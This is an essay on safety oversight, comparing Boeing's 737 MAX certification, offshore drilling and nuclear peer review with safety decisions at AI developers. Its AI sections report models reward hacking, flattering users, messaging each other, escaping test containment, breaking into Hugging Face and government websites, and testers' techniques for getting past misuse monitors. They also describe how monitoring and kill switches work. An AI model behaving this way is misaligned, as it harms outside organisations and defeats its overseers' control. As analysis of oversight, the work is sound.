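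### The defence of delegation

The Special Committee concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and had helped make aviation safer, although it recommended improvements. It noted that deaths on US airlines fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. The FAA relied on delegation throughout those years. If delegation were as dangerous as the 737 MAX suggests, one would expect more design failures in the record.

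The panel also considered whether Boeing had escaped scrutiny by certifying the 737 MAX as an amended version of an older aircraft, which limited the review to the parts that had changed or that the changes affected. It asked nearly everyone it interviewed whether applying for a new certificate would have produced a safer aircraft. The experts consistently said no, because the FAA would mostly have spent the extra effort re-examining parts with a long record of safe use. The panel still wanted future reviews to cover more thoroughly how a changed part interacts with the rest of the aircraft and how changes add up over time.

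This defence has weaknesses. The panel described its approach as "collaborative, not investigatory", and its interviewees included FAA and Boeing staff who had worked on the certification. The death rate cited in this defence covers only US airlines, so it omits the 346 people who died on foreign airlines in an aircraft model that the FAA had certified. Better training, air traffic control and maintenance also contributed to the decline, and nobody knows what the rate would have been if the FAA had kept more of the work.

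Still, the panel was right to ask how often delegation works. Accident investigations can't show this, because they start with a failure and trace its causes. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft, and investigators have examined very little of that work. The House committee examined only Boeing's ODA. Its findings show how delegation can fail, but not how often it fails compared with direct regulation.

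Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The emailed question about the single sensor stands out because that sensor later failed. Engineers on a large project ask many such questions, and investigators have little reason to collect the ones that colleagues answered correctly. Judging whether Boeing's staff were careless would require comparing this email with the others they received that month.

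Some of the evidence is stronger because it predates the crashes. Boeing recorded the ten-second test and its plan for describing MCAS years before either crash, so investigators did not depend on later memories. Three unions representing FAA staff also warned of the general danger in February 2017, a month before certification, though they had an interest in keeping work at the FAA. They argued that it went against human nature to expect a company under strong financial pressure always to judge its own compliance correctly, and that audits after approval would probably miss unsafe features.

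The FAA's draft review after the Lion Air crash found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no violation of the rules. If that is right, stricter enforcement would not have been enough, because the rules let Boeing keep important safety information to itself.

### What Congress and the FAA changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Boeing still appoints, pays and employs the people in its ODA unit, but the law gave the FAA a direct part in choosing and supervising them. The Senate committee lists the main changes:

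- The FAA must approve each member of the unit and assign safety advisers who can speak to them directly.
- It may not delegate work on safety-critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond.
- Manufacturers must run formal systems for finding and correcting safety risks.
- Employees of manufacturers and their suppliers gained legal protection for reporting problems.
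- Reviews of updated designs must consider the combined effect of all the changes.

The second change addresses the four-second assumption. However, the FAA, which had to carry out the law, was short of staff. In February 2021 the Inspector General found only 25 engineers and technical project managers overseeing Boeing's representatives. The FAA then missed a September deadline to review its staffing, and by November it had not formally proposed the rule on safety systems. It completed that rule in 2024.

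The FAA also stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX, and later did the same for the 787. These certificates confirm that an aircraft matches its approved design and is fit to fly. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. The FAA then limited Boeing's production of the 737 MAX. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the 2020 law reported that Boeing had reorganised its ODA unit in ways that reduced interference but still left room for retaliation.

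In September 2025 the FAA allowed Boeing to issue some of the final certificates again, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks. It had already renewed Boeing's wider delegation for three years from June 2025. In 2026 Boeing's employees still check designs on the regulator's behalf, under closer supervision than when they approved MCAS. Final certificates are easier to hand back because an inspector can compare an aircraft with its approved design. Judging whether a new design is safe depends much more on assumptions, and Boeing's assumptions about MCAS were wrong.

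### An oil regulator with mixed aims

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers. Oil flowed for 87 days from the well, which belonged mainly to BP. The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, regulated the safety of offshore drilling. It also leased seabed to oil companies and collected the government's share of their income. More drilling meant more revenue, which ran to billions of dollars a year, but stricter safety rules could slow drilling.

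The presidential commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster concluded that the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, had put revenue before safety for many years. The agency's inspectors lacked the training and resources to keep up with drilling in deep water. Shortly before the explosion, the crew and BP's managers misread a pressure test that indicated the well was not sealed. The agency's rules neither required this test nor explained how to carry it out. The agency began considering compulsory safety management programmes in 1991, but the industry preferred a voluntary approach, and the programmes became compulsory only after the disaster.

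The government then divided the agency's work among separate bodies for leasing, revenue and safety. A government that wants its AI companies to grow quickly, or to stay ahead of another country's, has a similar conflict. It could reduce the conflict by giving safety decisions to an agency with no responsibility for promoting the industry. That agency would still need technical expertise, which the Gulf regulator had lacked along with independence.

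### Peer review in nuclear power

The presidential commission recommended that oil companies copy the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American utilities founded INPO in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down that March, and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined.

About every two years, an INPO team that includes experienced staff from other companies visits each plant to watch the operators at work, question managers and look for weaknesses. INPO then grades the plant and presents the findings to the owner's chief executive. It does not publish the grades, but it has compared them at private meetings of the industry's chief executives, where a poor result is embarrassing. The reviewers know the work as well as the people they review, and confidentiality makes it easier for staff to speak openly. INPO's reviews therefore suffer less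 from the lack of expertise and access that often limits outside reviewers.

Many people inside and outside the industry credit the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) with much of the improvement in American nuclear plants since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Its contribution is hard to measure because every plant joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules after the same accident. INPO's peer reviews have also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through almost the full thickness of the reactor vessel's steel lid. The damage had developed over several years without INPO or federal inspectors catching it.

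INPO is also stronger because the regulator can close a plant and the owners share liability for a major accident. The industry's insurer considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums, so a poor review costs the owner money. After Three Mile Island, the owners believed that another accident anywhere in the country could end nuclear power for all of them. Most owners were also local monopolies when INPO was founded, so they lost little by showing one another how they worked.

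The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the regulator's power mattered. INPO criticised the plant's management repeatedly during the 1980s, but the owner did little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a damning assessment, much like its earlier criticism. This time the plant was earning nothing, and the company's top executives left.

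The oil industry responded to the presidential commission by creating the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011. It placed the centre inside the American Petroleum Institute, its main lobbying organisation, although the commission had warned against giving this role to a lobbying body. AI developers could send engineers to review each other's containment, and they have some of the same reasons to do so as nuclear plant owners. But they compete directly for customers and guard their methods closely. An AI version of INPO, the nuclear industry's peer-review body, would therefore need strict confidentiality rules and a regulator able to stop a company's work if it ignored the reviewers.

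## Case reports from AI developers: when safeguards were added and why

Most of what the public knows about safety decisions inside AI companies comes from the companies themselves, whereas Congress could demand Boeing's emails. Anthropic and OpenAI have described three such decisions in unusual detail. In one, Anthropic added protection before it was sure that a model needed it. In another, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that some of its testers doubted. In the third, OpenAI staff let a hacking test continue after an alarm. Two weeks later, models in such tests broke into another company's systems.

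### Anthropic's stricter protections for Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with the stricter protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its safety framework required these protections for any model that could significantly help a person with basic technical training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, Anthropic explained that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had reached this threshold, but that it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model.

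The test results left room for doubt. In one trial, people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with access to Opus 4 scored 63% on average, and those with only the internet scored 25%, according to the model's system card, the report of test results published with its release. Both averages were uncertain by about 13 points.

The framework gave the decision to the chief executive, Amodei, and the company's responsible scaling officer, co-founder Jared Kaplan. They applied more than 100 security measures to make the model harder to steal. For example, two people had to approve access to its weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy, and network limits slowed the flow of data out of the company's secure systems. Anthropic also added filters that scanned customers' conversations as they happened and blocked a narrow range of information about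 weapons.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers, had reported results for an earlier version of these filters. The filters cut the success rate of attempts to trick the model into giving dangerous answers from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computing by 23.7% and the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic called the extra computing for the released version moderate.

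Anthropic added the safeguards before it had determined whether the model was over the threshold, but its framework already favored doing so, because the company had to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show otherwise. Eight days before the release, Anthropic had also narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by some employees with access to the systems that handle the model's weights.

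The ASL-3 decision is good evidence that a company can act under uncertainty when it has decided in advance who has to prove what. It is weaker evidence that a company will give up revenue for safety, because the protections were ready and the release went ahead the same day. The protections also guarded mainly against thieves and dangerous customers, and did little about what a model might do while Anthropic was still testing it.

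### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged their anger or impulsive plans.

A week later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI traced the problem to how it had trained the model's values. It had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and had changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

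A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback makes up 30% of the total score, the honest answer gets 0.71 and the flattering one 0.69. At 40%, the flattering answer leads, 0.72 to 0.68. Training would then push the model towards flattery, although the main signal still scores the honest answer higher and nobody has decided to reward flattery. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights.

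The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically mention sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but they had no test for it that could inform a release decision. The company released the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' impressions, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

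In November 2025, The New York Times reported that people who received the new version in the trial were more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day, and that the team responsible for the model's tone had said something was wrong. OpenAI's account mentioned only positive signals from users. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this kind of error, since OpenAI could measure how much people liked the model but not whether it was good for them. Listening to the testers would probably have been a small sacrifice, because it would only have delayed one update to a product people were already using.

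OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly. By Sunday 27 April its staff could see a problem with the model's behaviour, and that night they changed its standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Users had noticed the problem and posted examples online, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to fix it.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems with honesty, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgment. It also planned to build tests for sycophancy, let some users try updates early and announce even small changes. An outside rule could have required OpenAI to record the testers' objection and name the person who overruled it, though a regulator could hardly have required a sycophancy test in advance when OpenAI had not thought to build one.

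### The decisions before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack and had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect their full ability. The tests therefore depended more than usual on containment.

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. It contains a dated record of what staff noticed and how they responded.

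| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw a model exchanging messages with others, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July response did not grasp that the models were communicating or why it mattered |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
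| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that models had compromised an internal service | They took the service offline, withdrew the models' access and fixed the weaknesses they had found |
| 7 July | The repairs were in place | Hacking tests resumed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Another alarm pointed to unusual activity | Staff began stopping the tests |
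| 20–21 July | Investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and then the public |

The models reached the internet again on 8 July, a day after testing resumed. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI did not notice this for another six days.

The decision of 27 June resembles the exchanges at Boeing. The on-call responders had correctly worked out which test was causing the activity, and they had the authority to recommend stopping the test, which would have delayed one evaluation. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the responders held the real authority, whatever formal authority the company's leaders had. The information from May might have changed the responders' advice, but it is unclear whether they had it.

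The resumption on 7 July is harder to excuse. By then OpenAI knew that its models had compromised an internal service, but it treated this mainly as a security fault. It had closed the known weaknesses without asking why the models were looking for them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company did not yet understand what the models' messages and internet access implied for containment and alignment.

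The containment failure began partly as a value-learning failure in training. Reward hacking had become more common during one of the main model's training runs, and graders had sometimes rewarded it. The hacking test then gave the models good reason to reward hack. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the models discussed with each other.

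OpenAI already ran automated monitors of models' written reasoning on many of its largest training runs and on most of its employees' use of coding models, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI conceded some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But as with Boeing's emails, hindsight makes the June alarm look clearer than it was. Whether OpenAI should have responded sooner depends largely on how many similar alarms had turned out to be harmless.

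### What OpenAI changed and what it cost

On 20 July OpenAI blocked the test that had led to the break-in, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model involved. It also paused the use of its most advanced models in research jobs that could run code or reach the internet, then decided case by case which could resume.

The two-week pause announced in August covered only reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. Smaller training jobs and work on products continued. The company also moved staff to security and alignment.

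OpenAI also made monitoring compulsory for all training and tests that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the break-in. For Astra, the rule covers every use of tools. Before the break-in, OpenAI had focused monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which did not include hacking tests with some of the safeguards switched off.

OpenAI's monitors use about 20% as much computing as the work they check. A spokesperson said that customers would not pay for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, but the company did not disclose how much of its computing it monitors. If it monitored half, monitoring would add about 10% to the total, and if it monitored a tenth, only 2%. The 20% therefore shows how much computing it takes to extend the safeguard to more work, but is a poor guide to how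 much OpenAI has given up overall. It is close to the 23.7% that Anthropic's researchers reported for their filters, though the two systems do different jobs.

OpenAI has acknowledged that this kind of monitoring does not catch all misbehaviour and can lead a model to hide its intentions. A developer that relied on it to save money on containment could be repeating the same mistake.

The alignment changes addressed the habits that training had reinforced. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that judge how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward a model for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping. New exercises teach models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources and to stay within their permissions during long tasks. OpenAI is also applying its main alignment methods at more stages of training for its most capable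 models, as it announced in August.

Experts consulted by Fortune estimated the computing cost of investigating the break-in at $4 million to $15 million. This excludes staff time and the delayed research, which OpenAI called a great cost without giving a figure. Stopping one test on 27 June would probably have cost far less than even the low estimate.

### The second pause

OpenAI's new safeguards failed within five weeks of the August announcement. On 20 September, a model that was supposed to be offline reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the network restrictions. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown did not work, and staff took about another two and a half hours to halt the run by hand.

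Detection had improved greatly since July, when OpenAI took 11 days to notice that its models had regained internet access. The speed at which staff stopped the work had not improved as much. If this alarm counted as severe, they took about five times as long as the 30 minutes the August rules allowed.

OpenAI then stopped more work than it had in August. It paused training, testing and all tool use by its most capable models, and it abandoned the affected model's training run for a new one. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The case had also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt to do so. Monitoring did detect the access, but this did not lead to a prompt stop.

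日本時事新聞 dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, but OpenAI's statement suggests a slower start. OpenAI stopped the affected run first, "subsequently" decided to pause the rest, and announced the wider pause about five days after the escape, so its other runs may have continued for part of that time. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) also gives 1 October as the date training resumed.

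OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases on 28 September, during the pause. In November it introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Once someone orders a halt, the model's output stops within 35 seconds, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. Output also stops if Control Room fails. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the remaining delay.

The 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order, so the system does not shorten the time people take to decide. In one type of emergency, nobody has to decide, because OpenAI's system now stops a job automatically when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. The September shutdown was supposed to be automatic too, so the value of this rule depends on how often OpenAI tests it.

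The November rules also require a safety review of the model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI says it will stop training or withhold the model. Its own staff and a board committee still judge whether the evidence is good enough.

### Incidents at Anthropic and Meta

In the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic's models had gained access to three organisations' systems, according to TechSpot. Meta blamed its incident on an independent testing company that had mistakenly left the model with internet access, according to a news story reposted by the office of US Representative Ted Lieu. Outside evaluators can therefore also create containment risks, which a rule covering only developers would miss.

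The disclosures make it less likely that OpenAI was unusually careless, because three competitors had also given hacking tools to capable models and overestimated the barriers around them. The timing suggests that one company's public failure prompted the others to check their own records, or made it easier for them to admit what they had found.

In August, Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down, and pointed to a 186-page risk report. According to The Next Web, the company reasoned that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. That condition matters because OpenAI had also believed that its test environment was secure. The two well-informed companies had looked at similar failures and reached opposite decisions about pausing, and outsiders had little basis for saying which was right.

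*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that by late September the heads of both companies were calling for development to slow down. This is consistent with Anthropic's refusal to pause alone, which the race model of Armstrong and colleagues would predict.

### Self-correction or a reaction to harm

A sympathetic observer could say that OpenAI corrected itself even though doing so hurt its interests. It published an embarrassing record of its own decisions, gave up weeks of training and delayed Astra while preparing to sell shares to the public. Nobody outside the company appears to have had the power to make it do these things. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought the effort looked genuine but that whether it lasted would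 depend on market pressure.

A critic could reply that OpenAI made these changes only after its models had harmed another company. OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for almost two months and already had the monitors, but it extended them to these tests only after the break-in. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew of its role, and had already found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, described OpenAI's first disclosure as publicity first and an apology second.

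OpenAI's own framework required it to slow down work on Astra after 7 August, when it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* notes that Anthropic had done much the same for biological weapons. OpenAI told reporters that the August safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and it might have added some of them without the break-in. The break-in and the Astra assessment happened within three weeks of each other, so nobody can separate their effects with confidence.

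The critic has the better case on monitoring. OpenAI knew how to protect these tests and had received warnings about them, and the missing step was small compared with what followed. The sympathetic account fits September better, when OpenAI stopped its most advanced work after its own monitors detected an escape, even though there was no sign that the model had damaged anyone's systems. But by then lawmakers were pressing OpenAI to slow down, and some had begun to cite the July incident in proposed laws, so the pause doesn't show what OpenAI would have done without outside scrutiny.

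In the earlier cases, the developers acted sooner on dangers for which they had already written down a response, though three cases are too few to establish a rule. Anthropic had a written threshold for weapons risk, a rule for uncertain evidence and two named people who had to decide. OpenAI had a similar rule for Astra and followed it. But it had no agreed way to act on the testers' unease about GPT-4o, and after July it had to clarify which concerns staff must pass on and who may stop or restart a run.

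### What the companies' own accounts leave out

The record of 27 June contains the advice to continue but not the reasons for it. The staff may have thought the activity harmless, or they may have worried about delaying results that colleagues needed. The published record is compatible with both explanations, but only the second would involve mixed motives. OpenAI described its document as a report on technical lessons and said it was still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents. Commercial pressure could have influenced the decision to restart on 7 July without appearing in a technical timeline.

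OpenAI's estimate that monitoring would have caught the models in time also deserves caution. The company made the estimate after it had used lessons from the incident to improve its review methods, and a monitor will usually do well on a case its designers have studied. The September alarm is better evidence because the monitors had to detect something new.

Legal risk affects what a company is willing to write. OpenAI's lawyers had hired the outside security firm that helped with the investigation, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI the week it published the report. The report admits serious errors, which makes it more believable on those points. But a company facing lawsuits has reason to describe a failure as an unforeseeable technical event rather than a decision someone could have made differently. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, investigated the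 models' behaviour separately.

Companies also choose which incidents to publish. According to 日本時事新聞, any OpenAI employee can propose an incident for disclosure, and the company's Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. Outsiders cannot see the incidents that nobody proposed or that the group withheld, so they cannot work out how often staff stop a dangerous run in time. Such interventions may be common but attract no attention.

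Even disclosed incidents can take months to emerge. In June 2026 an OpenAI model bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website for health statistics, but the authorities did not learn of it until September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had seen individual patients' records. That same month Transluce, an outside AI evaluator, reported that models apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had just published its own list of incidents on government sites but had not confirmed the one Transluce reported.

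## Developers' written commitments compared with what they did

Companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023. At a May 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen developers promised to write one, and four more joined later. By December 2025 only twelve had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Some laws now require the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, so disagreements about a framework's wording can become legal disputes.

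### From a test score to a release

OpenAI's release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 shows how a framework works in practice. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the "High" threshold for cybersecurity at a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Staff cannot safely test that directly, so they choose substitute tests and decide in advance which scores would suggest a model has reached the threshold.

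OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests of hacking ability: solving professional hacking puzzles, exploiting real flaws in web applications, and attacking a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the level required for "High" on all three. It succeeded in 90% of attempts on the web flaws, compared with 87% for its predecessor, which OpenAI had judged too inconsistent for "High". With 34 flaws and three attempts at each, the difference was about three more successes. Passing the tests did not prove that the model had reached the "High" threshold, partly because the simulated network lacked the defences of a real target. OpenAI treated the model as "High" because it could no longer rule this out.

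Test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which can declare that a model has crossed the threshold, declare that it has not, or ask for more research. For a model at "High" in cybersecurity, the framework requires three protections:

- security controls against theft of the model
- safeguards against misuse, before customers get access
- safeguards against misalignment, before large-scale use inside the company

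A second report describes the safeguards and the remaining risk. To prevent misuse of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations and asked frequent users of its riskier abilities to verify their identity. Testers found six techniques that reliably got past the monitor. OpenAI decided that these did not justify delaying the release, because it had other safeguards to back up the monitor and would fix the gaps.

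That decision depended on judgment, because the framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but sets no numerical threshold. The Safety Advisory Group only advises. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks", and can therefore grant an exception. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them, although the board can reverse a decision.

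### How outsiders score the promises

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for SaferAI, which works on AI risk management, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and gave a quotation and reasons for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would have scored 54% overall.

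| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from matching the best peer on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest for governance, where companies could copy arrangements from other industries. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was 0%, and only Anthropic, at 75%, described such a post in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including a pause in development, and left it unclear who could veto a decision. An outsider would struggle to predict what such a company would do, or to show afterwards that it had broken a commitment.

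These scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may take more or fewer precautions than it promised. The scoring also reflects a particular view of good practice, because its criteria follow an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the assessment. But readers can check each score against the quotation beside it.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies' conduct as well as their documents, using 37 indicators that include safety tests, incidents and the treatment of whistleblowers. Seven experts reviewed evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, and graded each company from A to F in six areas. They chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades. Overall, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. For their safety frameworks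 alone, the top three received a B−, a C+ and a C.

The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that several panel members share its concerns. One of them, Sneha Revanur, leads the advocacy group Encode, whose general counsel had publicly criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. The institute keeps each member's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how much any one member affected the result. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models for others to adapt. Mistral and three other companies did not answer the institute's survey. All four finished in the bottom five, so missing information may have lowered some grades.

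Both assessments rank Anthropic first, but they are not fully independent, because the index judges frameworks under the same four headings as Stelling and colleagues. The institute also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. That finding depends less on the panel's opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

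### Safeguards that depend on a rival's behaviour

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework for cases where another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" abilities and no comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", but it must first rigorously confirm that such a release has happened. It must also announce the change publicly, ensure that the change does not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". In a shorter version for the public, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to that line at the time.

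The clause makes most sense for misuse. If criminals can already get the same help from a competitor's unprotected model, OpenAI's filters prevent less harm than before, while still blocking legitimate customers. The reasoning is much weaker for containment. An OpenAI model that escaped from a test would add to the danger even if a competitor had already released a model carelessly. Yet the clause covers all the safeguards in a capability area, without distinguishing misuse from containment.

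The third condition is also less protective than it sounds. If a competitor released a similar model with much weaker safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own almost to that level and still be the more careful of the two. Only the first condition would prevent this, and OpenAI judges whether it has met that condition. The Safety Advisory Group also considers competitors' releases in its ordinary assessments, where OpenAI does not have to announce a change.

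### Anthropic's withdrawn commitment

Anthropic had made a stronger promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, which was to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says later versions kept the basic structure until 24 February 2026, when Anthropic released a substantially different one. The new version dropped the commitment to pause on its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) opens with a chapter called "Our Recommendations for Industry-Wide Safety" and has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". It also provides for regular risk reports and sets rules for outside review of them.

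Anthropic's main public explanation was competition. Thomas quotes the company as saying it did not feel it made sense to make "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, attributes the remark about competitors to Jared Kaplan, one of the two people who had to approve the stricter protections for Claude Opus 4.

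Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. On his account, people who thought the policy was binding had misread it. However, a promise that lapses when competitors refuse to match it gives the public little protection when developers are racing each other, which is when the public needs it most.

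Karnofsky also gave a reason unrelated to fairness between companies. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". When one test result could stop a company's main project, everyone who interprets that result has a reason to read it favourably. Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments, and its decision to protect Opus 4 before it was sure of the danger gives that view some support. His argument counts against strict thresholds only when the company that sets them also judges whether its systems have reached them.

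### Whether a pledge by one company helps

The case for withdrawing the pledge is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives a way to check this. In its example of five teams with μ = 2, e = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If one team commits to full safety and the other four carry on as before, its chance of winning falls from 20% to about 3%, while the chance of disaster falls only from 60% to 58%.

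The result changes if the other teams believe the pledge. They then face one fewer serious rival and can be more careful, so their safety level rises to about 0.48 and the chance of disaster falls to about 50%. The pledging team still gives up most of its chance of winning, which explains why a company would want to withdraw. But the public gains more from a pledge that competitors trust, and a company that has withdrawn one will be harder to believe next time.

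A pause can also be temporary. OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced work twice in 2026 without an agreement among its competitors. It said one pause hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, but it remained one of the leading developers. Those pauses lasted weeks, whereas Anthropic's old commitment could have required it to stop for as long as the protections were missing, which might have hurt it much more.

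### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that OpenAI broke a commitment when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It said that the model's "High" rating in cybersecurity required safeguards against misalignment and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, the company may also have violated a California law that requires developers to follow their own frameworks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied. The state's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

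The dispute is about how to read one row of a table in the framework. The column listing safeguards for "High" cybersecurity includes "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal use, with no further condition. The next column describes the risk that a model might defeat OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning an ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI takes this description to mean that only models with long-range autonomy need the safeguards. In the system card, the company called its wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions.

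Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that the text did not look ambiguous to him. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. The critics' reading fits the text better, because OpenAI could easily have put the condition in the column that lists what it must do. OpenAI's reading is still possible, since a safeguard is meant to address the risk described next to it.

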